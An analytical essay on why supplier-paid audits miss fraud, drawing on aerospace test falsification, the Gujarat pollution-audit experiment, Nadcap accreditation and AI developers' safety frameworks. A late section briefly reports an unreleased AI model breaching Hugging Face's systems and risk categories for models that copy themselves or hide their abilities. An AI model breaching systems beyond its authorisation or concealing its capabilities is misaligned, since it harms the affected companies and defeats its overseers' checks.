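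Watching the work is a stronger check, but advance notice of a visit weakens it. Balius had technicians run the testing machine faster than the standard allowed and slow it down before customer visits or laboratory audits. The laboratory used the correct speed during visits, but the visitors had no way to know what it did for the rest of the year.

Audits can also miss fraud because they check only a sample of records. Suppose one test record in 100 is false, and an auditor follows three randomly chosen jobs with one record each. The auditor has about a 3% chance of seeing a false record, and ten such audits have about a 26% chance of finding at least one. If one record in ten is false, a single audit has a 27% chance. These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows what share of Sapa's records were false, and they assume the auditor would recognise a false record on sight.

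An auditor who traced a certificate back to the original handwritten form at Sapa's smaller plant had a reasonable chance of exposing the first scheme, because the form might have shown correction fluid or a number in the wrong ink. The manager knew this and told an employee to keep Balius away from the filing cabinet. To expose the second scheme, an auditor would have needed the testing machine's raw output or a log of who had changed each entry. Such data may not survive. Investigators could not recover the original files for one suspect order from 2007.

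Better technical skill would not have solved the problem. Nadcap's criteria for testing laboratories now include proficiency testing, in which laboratories typically test comparable samples to see whether their results agree. This can reveal a badly adjusted machine or a poorly trained technician, but Sapa's staff often had accurate results and changed them because they showed that the metal had failed. Sending samples to an outside laboratory did not help either. In May 2002 one such laboratory correctly reported that four samples had failed, but it sent the report to Sapa, whose staff altered it before certifying the metal. Sending a copy directly to the customer would have made this deception much harder.

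Independent retesting doesn't rely on the supplier's records. NASA later tested metal from the 2007 order and it failed, although Sapa's certificate showed a pass. But NASA says it cannot retest every component, so it pays suppliers to test and certify some of them. A buyer could retest a random sample without telling the supplier in advance which pieces it would choose. After the fraud, Sapa installed equipment that automated the tests, which gives technicians fewer chances to change a number. It also audited its laboratories with help from an outside expert, S&P Global (2015) reported.

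People inside the company knew about the fraud long before any customer did. The technician who complained in 2014 offered to show the plant manager what was happening and expected to be fired if the quality managers saw the email. A visiting auditor who could pass complaints directly to the buyers might have learned more by interviewing technicians in private than by reading the laboratory's records.

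## Do assessors paid by the supplier report what they find?

Auditors who visited Sapa may have seen nothing wrong, because its staff hid the fraud. In other cases an auditor sees a fault, or would with a little more work, but has a financial reason not to report it.

An auditor who cares only about money gains from a false pass when:

F > p × L

F is the future profit that the false pass protects, p is the chance that someone discovers it, and L is what the auditor would then lose through lawsuits, departing clients or a ban. Suppose an auditor makes $5,000 a year in profit from a supplier and expects to keep that client for six more years, so F is $30,000. If the chance of discovery is 2% and discovery would cost the auditor $500,000, p × L is $10,000. That is less than F, so the false pass is profitable. The table shows what happens when a scheme changes who chooses the auditor, who pays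 and who re-checks the work. All the numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | F | p | L | p × L | Does a false pass pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier chooses and pays, few re-checks | $30,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Central pool pays, supplier still chooses | $30,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Central pool pays, scheme assigns auditors at random | $3,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $10,000 | No |
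| Supplier chooses and pays, scheme re-checks one audit in five | $30,000 | 20% | $500,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Same re-checks, weak penalty | $30,000 | 20% | $50,000 | $10,000 | Yes |

Central payment achieves little by itself, because a supplier that still chooses its auditor can drop a strict one. Random assignment removes most of F, though the table still includes $3,000 for bribes and favours. Re-checks work only if auditors who are caught face a serious penalty. A higher fee can also help, because a ban would then lose the auditor more income. If the buyer chooses and pays the auditor, and wants to hear about faults, F can even be negative, because strict auditors win more work.

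The inequality leaves out the auditor's conscience, which may be the main reason many audits are honest. It also leaves out the money an auditor saves by not doing the work, for example by inventing a measurement instead of taking it. This saving belongs on the left-hand side with F.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose, paid and re-checked the auditors of industrial plants. A 1996 court order required the more polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to measure air and water pollution in three seasons. The scheme's formal safeguards required auditors to be recertified every two years, allowed the regulator to ban those who filed false reports, and barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row.

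Low fees suggested that many auditors were skipping the measurements. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, then roughly $800. Plants that reported a payment said they paid 24,000 rupees on average. In interviews, auditors and plants said that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

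The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. They randomly selected about half for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit.
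- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-measurements. Auditors also failed to report that some plants were very clean, perhaps because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

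Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting persisted, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-measurements.

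Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network that ran the study, gives the reduction as 28%. The reduction came mostly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits with how the regulator used its powers, which gave only the worst polluters much reason to fear an honest report. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

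The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

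The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the pay incentive had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could return a higher fee to the plant as a kickback. Re-checks alone would give auditors little incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency would still help them get rehired by plants.

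Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. 3ie, which supported the study, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015 but still had no on-site re-checks four years later. Officials scrutinised the auditors' reports instead. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't choose a friendly one for a plant, but the plants still pay the fixed fee. This version lowers F without doing much to raise p, since an official who reads a report can't easily tell an invented number from a real one. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have delayed the re-checks.

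### Who paid for factory audits

Clothing and toy brands hire auditing companies to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. The brand either pays for the audit or has the factory pay. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours, wages and safety. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results.

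| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| Factory or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, instead of all-male | About 5% more |
| Mixed team, instead of all-male | 7% more |
| Best-trained team member has taken one more training course | 2% more |

Teams with a longer-serving member also reported more violations, although each extra year added less. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Teams reported slightly more violations in unannounced audits than in announced ones, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

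Buyers nearly always decided who paid for the audit, and the auditing company's managers said that a factory's record did not drive the decision. This makes it less likely that the 8% gap reflects worse factories in one group. However, nobody re-inspected the factories, so the study can't show how many violations either group of auditors missed. A higher count could also come from a fussier auditor rather than a more accurate one.

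Reports were milder when the factory paid, as suppliers do under Nadcap, but the effect was much smaller than the distortion in Gujarat. This is probably because the brands usually decided which factories to audit. An auditing company that wants more work from a brand has a reason to satisfy that brand even when the factory pays.

The result for returning auditors points to a problem that the inequality leaves out, because auditors can become lenient without weighing future fees against the risk of discovery. Short and colleagues suggest that auditors who return to a factory tend to look for what they found last time and may become friendly with its managers. Rotating auditors would help, but a new auditor has to learn how the client works. For complicated clients, Duflo and colleagues think assignments of more than one year may be better.

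Some findings never reach the written report. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, describes auditors who were asked to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails. A count of violations in written reports would omit these findings.

### Two certified suppliers

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. It had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, to assess its quality system, as European law required before it could sell the implants. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union recorded that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times over ten years and announced every visit in advance. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors discovered the silicone in 2010.

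In 2013, a French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud. Courts reached different conclusions about TÜV Rheinland, which says PIP deceived it. The European court ruled that such an assessor has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but must act on evidence that a product may break the rules. Germany's highest civil court then rejected the claim of the woman who had brought the case. In 2021, a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. These rulings do not show that TÜV Rheinland knowingly issued a false pass. But an assessor has less reason to look hard if courts may excuse it for not looking and could take more than a decade to establish any liability. European rules adopted in 2017 now require at least one unannounced audit every five years.

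In August 2012, Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people. Short and colleagues note that locked emergency exits and barred windows, which violated the standard, trapped some of the workers. A Pakistani court found in 2020 that the fire was arson and sentenced two men to death, but the exits should have been open regardless of how the fire started.

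A complaint against the certifier, the Italian firm RINA, under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies ended without a settlement. Survivors and relatives also sued KiK, the German retailer that was the factory's main customer, but a German court dismissed the case in 2019 because they had filed too late. KiK had earlier agreed to pay about $5 million in compensation. The buyer paid more than the certifier, so the certifier's L may have been low even after hundreds of deaths.

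### Auditors for software and AI

Software companies often need a security certificate before large customers will buy from them, and some use a compliance platform that prepares the evidence and introduces them to an auditor. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports an anonymous accusation that one platform, Delve, fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. The founders deny this and call it a smear campaign, according to The Tech (2026), a student newspaper at MIT. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the accusation, so it is not evidence that the fraud happened. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, Delve said it would remove substandard audit firms from its network and offer free re-audits. An auditor may depend on a platform's recommendations for clients, which can create the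 same incentive as being hired by the supplier.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose several protections for audits of leading AI developers. They want disclosure of auditors' financial ties and standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry, since a future job with the client can influence an auditor as much as a future fee. Disclosure helps readers judge a report but does not change F, whereas the contract terms and waiting period would reduce it. They also propose an oversight body with the power to revoke auditors' accreditation, which could raise both p and L.

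Gujarat's solution would be harder to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. The experiment began with 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants, so most auditors didn't depend much on any single plant. An AI auditor with five equally valuable clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

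### How much pressure suppliers can put on Nadcap

A Nadcap supplier pays for its audit, but PRI assigns the auditor and the buyers decide whether the supplier passes. A heat treater that dislikes a strict Nadcap auditor can't switch to a more lenient program, because the prime contractors don't accept any alternative to Nadcap. Some US federal schemes, by contrast, let a company hire its own assessor.

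In a metal finishers' forum thread that opens with a question from singh (2021), the owner of a nine-person British plating firm complains that Nadcap is a monopoly. Any approved body could certify the firm to ISO 9001 for £700, the owner says, whereas Nadcap would cost between £5,000 and £10,000. Competition would probably make Nadcap audits cheaper, but it would also let suppliers look for a lenient auditor. Another supplier on the forum calls the auditors inflexible "nitpickers". These complaints do not suggest that suppliers can easily buy a pass, but most are old anecdotes, and a supplier with a lenient auditor would have no reason to complain.

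PRI also has more financial reason to satisfy the buyers than to protect one supplier's fees. At the rough average fee worked out earlier, a shop with three accreditations would provide only about 0.05% of PRI's yearly programme revenue. PRI could lose far more if a prime stopped requiring accreditation, since many suppliers might then stop paying for audits.

The scheme is weaker on p, the chance of discovering a false or careless report. PRI's engineers and the task groups rely on the auditor's written account, much as Gujarat's officials do. Primes still do some of their own audits, and these could serve as back-checks if the primes compared their findings with the Nadcap auditor's.

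PRI has tried to make its auditors more consistent. MFN's *Consistency and Globalization* (2013), a column in a metal-finishing magazine, describes a draft procedure written by PRI staff, auditors, suppliers and buyers including Boeing and Rolls-Royce. The draft included standard initial training with a test after each module and recommended technical knowledge exams. Task groups would receive a standard set of data to help them spot possible problems, and buyers would observe some audits. The column gives no results.

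Training is a promising part of the plan, since better-trained teams reported more violations in the factory study. Comparing auditors' records could also help but would take time. If the number of findings per audit has a standard deviation of four, another invented figure, the yearly average for an auditor who does about 17 audits would have a standard error of about one finding. One year's data therefore could not reliably identify an auditor who reports one finding fewer per audit than colleagues.

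Auditors can also agree with one another and still be wrong. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors' results were very similar because most of them wrote down a number just below the limit. Observing an audit shows whether the auditor can do the job well, but an auditor may be more careful when a buyer is watching. A second auditor who visited some shops unannounced soon afterwards, without seeing the first report, would provide better evidence of what the first had missed. Nadcap could also copy Gujarat's bonus for accuracy, but it shouldn't pay a bonus for each fault found, since that would encourage auditors to invent faults.

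### When the buyer needs the parts

Under Nadcap, the people who decide do not depend on the supplier's fees, but they may depend on its parts. The inequality applies to them too, with F as the cost of losing the supplier. Suppose that rejecting a heat treater would delay production and cost a prime $5 million. If the shop's bad parts have a 2% chance of causing a failure that is traced to it, and that failure would cost the prime $100 million, then p × L is $2 million and the prime gains from approval. These numbers are also invented, but the cost of a delay is immediate, while a brittle part might take years to fail, and the manager who approved the shop may have changed jobs by then.

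Several primes sit on each task group, which makes it harder for one of them to rescue a favoured supplier. A prime that buys nothing from that supplier isn't hurt by a delay, so it can insist on a proper correction. But it may prefer not to make trouble for another prime whose support it could need when one of its own suppliers is under review. The protection is weakest when most of the primes in the group rely on the same supplier, because a rejection would then hurt nearly everyone who votes.

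PRI and the primes could test for this kind of capture with their existing records. They could compare the task groups' decisions after similar audit findings at two kinds of shops: those that are a prime's only source for a process and those with many competitors. If the task groups accepted weaker corrections from the only-source shops, the buyers' need for parts would be the likely reason.

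## Do standards written by industry weaken or fall behind?

Even an honest auditor mostly finds the faults that the checklist covers, and at Nadcap the buyers and suppliers write the checklist. Their standard could drift in any of four ways:

- Weakening: the scheme owner drops or relaxes a requirement, or checks it less often.
- Lag: the requirements stay the same while the technology changes.
- Trimming: members keep only the requirements that they all accept, and leave out those that matter to one or two of them.
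- Checklist learning: suppliers get better at satisfying the auditor without getting better at the work.

A scheme can have one of these problems without the others. For example, a checklist that grows stricter every year may still lag behind a technology that changes faster.

### Has Nadcap relaxed its requirements?

No published study seems to compare Nadcap's checklists over time, so the evidence on weakening is indirect. Some of it concerns merit status, which allows suppliers to go longer between audits. Machinery reports that in 2010 the Nadcap Management Council wanted 80% of eligible suppliers to reach merit. PRI described merit suppliers as the "crème de la crème", even though the goal was for most eligible suppliers to have that status.

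If 80% of suppliers move from a 12-month to an 18-month interval, the number of audits falls by 27%, or by 40% if the same suppliers move to 24 months. The council can reach such a target by helping suppliers improve or by making merit easier to get. There is no sign that it made merit easier to get, and suppliers of nondestructive testing had already passed the target in 2009. But a scheme owner that sets a target for good results should also publish any changes to the conditions for earning them, so that outsiders can tell whether suppliers improved or the conditions became easier to meet.

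The task group for nondestructive testing has also shortened some audits. Aerospace Testing International describes a programme to accredit the national boards that oversee inspectors' qualifications. Suppliers can then skip many of the base checklist's questions about qualifications. The boards may judge qualifications better than a visiting auditor could, so this isn't necessarily a weaker check, but auditors verify less at the supplier's own site.

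### How far behind the technology are the criteria?

Some lag is unavoidable, because Nadcap's audit questions can't go beyond published specifications. 3D Printing Industry quotes Freeman, the PRI engineer, saying Nadcap is "not a specification writing body". This limit protects suppliers from demands that no customer has put in a contract, but it also means auditors can't check for a new hazard until a specification covers it.

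Metal 3D printers are an example. In 2014, a machine that melts metal powder typically had one or two lasers. Some now have 12, and some Chinese manufacturers are moving towards 36 or 64. Freeman says the machines' makers have not fully resolved how spatter and gas flow can interact when more lasers are running. An auditor may know about this problem but have no audit question under which to record it.

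The table gives the main dates for Nadcap's additive-manufacturing criteria.

| Process | Steps |
|---|---|
| Metal powder-bed printing | Work began in 2013; first checklist early 2017; revised checklist April 2025, effective that August |
| Metal powder production | Checklist in development in September 2022; trial audits from 2023 to early 2025; criteria in use in 2025 |
| Directed energy deposition, which melts powder or wire as the machine adds it | Checklist June 2025; first audits late 2025 |
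| Laser printing with plastic powder | Ballot by mid-2025; test audit March 2026; first audits due late 2026 |
| Printing with plastic filament | Ballot by mid-2025; test audit due September 2026 |
| Cold spray, which builds up metal without melting it | Publication likely in early 2027 |

The first checklist took about four years, and some subscribers still had no mandate in 2025, twelve years after the work began. The checklist for powder production took at least two and a half years after Quality Digest reported that Nadcap was developing it. Plastics came last, although Freeman says hundreds of thousands of printed plastic parts were already flying. Most of them are in cabin interiors, so starting with metal was probably sensible.

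The delay continues after publication. According to Modern Casting's *Nadcap and the Foundry Industry*, audits under a new checklist usually can't start until at least 90 days after it comes out. Customers then have to issue their own mandates, and most give suppliers a year or more to comply.

On the other hand, Nadcap has kept expanding its coverage, from 15 process categories in 2010 to 26 now. The count slightly overstates the growth, because a new category can come from splitting an old one. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reports that the welding group handled powder-bed printing until additive manufacturing got its own task group. Adding powder production, however, extended Nadcap's coverage up the supply chain. After the titanium document forgeries, a group that had dealt with counterfeit electronics began writing criteria for fasteners and raw materials. A new group on the cyber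 security of physical products first met in October 2025.

Nadcap has also found gaps in the checking of old technology. NPL, Britain's national measurement institute, promotes Nadcap accreditation to suppliers and cites a Nadcap study of more than 300 of them. The study found 2,270 compliance problems with measurement, roughly seven per supplier. It also found that some suppliers were releasing nonconforming products to customers. General quality audits had missed basic faults. Nadcap responded with a measurement and inspection programme. PRI earns fees from each new programme, which gives it an incentive to find gaps, but that incentive is useful if the gaps are real.

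The scheme therefore catches up, but doing so can take years and sometimes requires an incident. That delay may be tolerable in heat treating, where a furnace bought 20 years ago can still do good work, but it would be much less so for a technology that changes substantially between audits.

### What one customer needs and the others don't

MFN's *Supplier Audits and Nadcap* (2023) reports that a growing number of aircraft makers have resumed their own supplier audits, because a Nadcap audit can miss company-specific requirements. The column names no aircraft makers and gives no figures. Its contact, Christian Tyroll, has an address at Norican Group, which sells equipment for blasting and peening (strengthening metal by pelting it with small shot). His employer could gain if more audits led suppliers to buy better equipment. But the column is favorable to Nadcap, and the problem it describes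 is plausible.

An aircraft maker can change its own specification and pass the change to suppliers through their contracts. Adding the same change to a shared checklist takes much longer, and the task group then has to mark it as not applicable to everyone else. Even a requirement on the checklist may go unchecked if the supplier has none of that customer's parts on site during the audit. Nadcap auditors try to prevent this by recording which customers, parts, machines and operators they have covered, so that the next auditor can choose different ones.

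The record helps only if the shop is working on the right parts at the next audit. Suppose a shop works on a certain customer's parts on 30% of days, and audits fall on unrelated days. The chance that three audits in a row miss those parts is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. With 24 months between audits, the requirement could go unchecked for more than four years. The 30% is invented, but the real figure may well be lower for small customers of large shops.

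Nadcap's customer supplements limit what the shared audit leaves out, and the primes can send their own auditors to concentrate on the remaining gaps, as MFN predicts. Sending them gives up some of the savings from sharing, but it is better than relying on a single checklist that cannot serve every customer.

Trimming probably gets worse as a scheme takes in more kinds of buyers. Freeman made this point about a rival certification from the standards body ASTM. That certification covers the car, medical and power industries as well as aerospace, so its specifications are more generic. Freeman was defending his employer's scheme, but his reasoning is sound.

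### Learning to pass

Suppliers can read the criteria in advance and prepare for every question. This is mostly good, since a shop that buys the right lamp because it read the checklist has improved. Preparation becomes a problem when a supplier learns to produce the evidence without the competence it is meant to show.

AI makes some of that evidence easier to produce. Freeman said AI-drafted replies to simulated audit findings were 80 to 85% usable, whereas two years earlier they had been "junk". 3D Printing Industry doesn't explain how usability was measured, and simulated findings lack the complications of a real shop. Models have also improved since, so the figure is probably out of date.

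Now that AI can write a convincing account of a fault's root cause, such an account is weaker evidence than it used to be that the supplier understands its process. Merit rules also penalise late replies, which gives suppliers another reason to use AI. Using it isn't necessarily dishonest, because a small shop may have fixed the fault properly and just be bad at writing. Still, reviewers should give more weight to evidence a language model can't supply, such as a technician's demonstration or new test pieces, and to whether the fault has returned by the next audit.

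PRI could test for checklist learning by adding a few new questions on an existing process, based on specifications suppliers must already follow, and not showing them to shops until the visit. Shops that did well on the old questions and badly on the new ones would probably have learned the checklist and neglected the specification. Findings that recur across many shops are harder to interpret. In a later column, Tyroll argues that they often come from ambiguities or gaps in the specifications themselves, and wants the industry to report them to the standards bodies.

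### Forest certification over eight years

Researchers have measured changes in standards more carefully in forestry. Two programmes certify much of the commercially harvested timberland in the United States. Environmental groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), and the forest industry's trade association founded the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as an alternative friendlier to the industry. *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) compared the two programmes' written requirements from 2008 to 2016.

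The researchers used a list of 48 social and environmental issues, such as clearcutting, logging near streams and workers' rights, to separate three measures that earlier studies had often confused. Scope is the share of the issues that a programme addresses at all. Prescriptiveness is the share on which it sets mandatory requirements. Performance level is how demanding a requirement is, for example how large a clearcut may be. They could mostly compare performance levels only issue by issue, because a clearcut limit and a wage rule have no common unit.

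Neither programme weakened overall. Their scope hardly changed, and both became more prescriptive, though the FSC's American standard did so to a greater degree. Judge-Lord and colleagues call this pattern "upwardly divergent". The SFI, the industry's programme, often covered the same issues as the FSC in softer terms. On old-growth forest, for example, the FSC barred companies from harvesting certain old trees, while the SFI asked them to support conservation programmes. The FSC's new requirements were more likely to cost companies money, and many of the SFI's may have benefited them.

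An industry programme can therefore add requirements every few years and still avoid the expensive ones, so the number of requirements is a poor measure of strictness. The study did not cover auditing or enforcement, and a strict rule may achieve less than a lenient one if nobody checks compliance with it. The parallel with Nadcap is also imperfect, because the SFI came from the companies it certifies, whereas Nadcap's buyers want stricter processes at their suppliers. The SFI also had a rival that might have made it stricter, although the researchers could not establish whether either programme was reacting to the other.

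### AI developers rewrite their own rules

AI developers' safety frameworks are closer to the SFI than to Nadcap, because the company that has to meet the standard also writes it. Anthropic and OpenAI both made large changes to theirs in 2025 and 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

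Anthropic reasoned that total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It kept some conditional promises. For example, if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk.

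The change matters most for models that speed up AI research. Anthropic's 2025 policy required, at minimum, security against theft by state-level attackers for any model that could cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI development. The 2026 policy lists security of roughly that standard among its recommendations for the industry, while Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal development and published risk reports. The comparison is inexact because the two policies define their thresholds differently. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 securities filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the newer threshold, based on the models it expects to build.

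Anthropic also made smaller cuts. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, because it thought the promise added needless complexity. That May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand. It argued that the main danger at that level came from many users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

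It also added requirements. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must see the redacted material and comment publicly. The company also sets dated safety goals, which it calls public goals and "not hard commitments". According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met one of these goals almost three months early when it finished an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards.

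This looks somewhat like the forestry result, since a report is far less burdensome than a halt in development. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, is less critical in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Even with the weaker wording, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But a customer can't rely on a voluntary pause as it could on a contract term.

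OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company tests for severe risks and decides on safeguards. OpenAI had said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. After a revision in April 2025, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar, Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI also reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Like Anthropic, OpenAI fears being the only company bound by a strict rule. Nadcap's primes avoid this problem by imposing the same requirement on competing suppliers.

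The same revision ended OpenAI's specific tests of how persuasive its models are. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk on that measure, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said it would deal with manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use the models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The company also added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities.

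By August 2026, OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, had fallen behind its models. One unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another seemed close to the framework's critical threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing, and that the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety case before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers early guidelines,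 but the company was still writing the full framework.

OpenAI could respond within weeks because it didn't need anyone else's agreement. A Nadcap task group can take years to pilot and ballot a checklist. But a heat treater that can't meet a Nadcap requirement has to persuade its customers to drop it, while an AI developer can revise its own framework without asking its customers.

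## What happens to a supplier that fails?

A Nadcap supplier with faults usually gets a chance to correct them. Macha (2019), a consultant writing in an electronics trade magazine, says suppliers commonly receive about 20 findings or more at their first attempt. Nadcap grants accreditation only after the supplier has closed them all, so the mildest penalty is a delay. The table lists the penalties roughly in order of severity, except for the warning to customers, which is last because PRI can send it at any stage.

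| Sanction | Usual trigger | Effect on the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconformance | The shop fails to meet an audit criterion | It has to find the root cause and correct the fault |
| Follow-up audit | Findings suggest a systemic problem, or a major one may have affected parts | It hosts another visit |
| Loss of merit | Audit results get worse or replies come late | It has more frequent audits |
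| Failed audit | Findings exceed PRI's limits | It gets no accreditation from that audit, and PRI tells the subscribers |
| Withdrawal | The scheme ends an existing accreditation | It can't take new work from customers that require accreditation |
| Supplier advisory | A fault may have affected products | Primes and government representatives get an immediate warning |

PRI sets the failure limits per auditor day, so a long audit can produce more findings than a short one without the supplier failing. This is reasonable, because a long audit usually covers more checklists. PRI sets separate limits for major findings and for total findings, and calls a failure caused by too many findings a "Mode B" failure.

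Macha warns that a failed audit can damage a supplier's reputation, because PRI reports it to the companies that subscribe to the scheme. Before Nadcap, Airbus might not have found out that a shop had failed Rolls-Royce's audit. Sharing the result makes a failed audit much more harmful to the supplier, even if no customer cancels an order.

### When bad parts may have shipped

Correcting a furnace doesn't fix the parts it has already treated, so PRI has two classes for findings that affect products. Type P means the fault may have affected parts, and Type C means parts are confirmed to be unfit for use. For example, if a heat treater's thermometer was out of calibration, its parts might still be sound. If test pieces from the same batch then broke below the required strength, the shop would have much stronger evidence of bad parts.

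The supplier has 21 days to respond with evidence that might reduce the finding's severity. 3D Printing Industry quotes Freeman saying a finding can become minor if test pieces and tensile samples "still meet customer requirements". A systemic problem remains a major finding even if the parts are good.

According to Boeing, the advisory system alerts primes and government representatives to possible product problems immediately, without the 21-day wait. They can then set aside suspect parts while the supplier investigates. These alerts are probably Nadcap's most useful sanction for safety, because they deal with the parts as well as the supplier's status.

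The evidence for a downgrade still comes from the supplier, and a shop that falsifies test results could falsify this evidence too. Even honestly reported tests can miss defects. If 2% of a batch is brittle and the shop tests five randomly chosen pieces, there is a 90% chance that all five pass. Before releasing the rest of the batch, customers should ask how many pieces the shop tested and who chose them.

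### How many suppliers fail?

3D Printing Industry reports that a "very small" number of the more than 6,200 audits a year end in failure, but gives no figure. A failure rate of 1% would mean about 62 failed audits a year, and a rate of 0.1% would mean about six. PRI does not appear to publish a withdrawal rate either.

Even an exact failure rate would be hard to interpret. If auditors never fail a good shop, then:

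failure rate = share of shops that deserve to fail × share of those that the audit fails

The failure rate alone is not enough to judge how well an audit works. A 1% failure rate could mean that 1% of shops deserve to fail and the audit catches all of them, or that 20% deserve to fail and the audit catches only one in 20 of those.

There are good reasons to expect a low failure rate. Suppliers can read the questions and audit themselves first, and a shop that expects to fail can postpone its application. Most audits are of shops that have passed before. The scheme also favors correction over exclusion, so a supplier can have many faults, fix them all and not be counted as a failure. But the rate would also be low if auditors missed faults or task groups accepted weak corrections.

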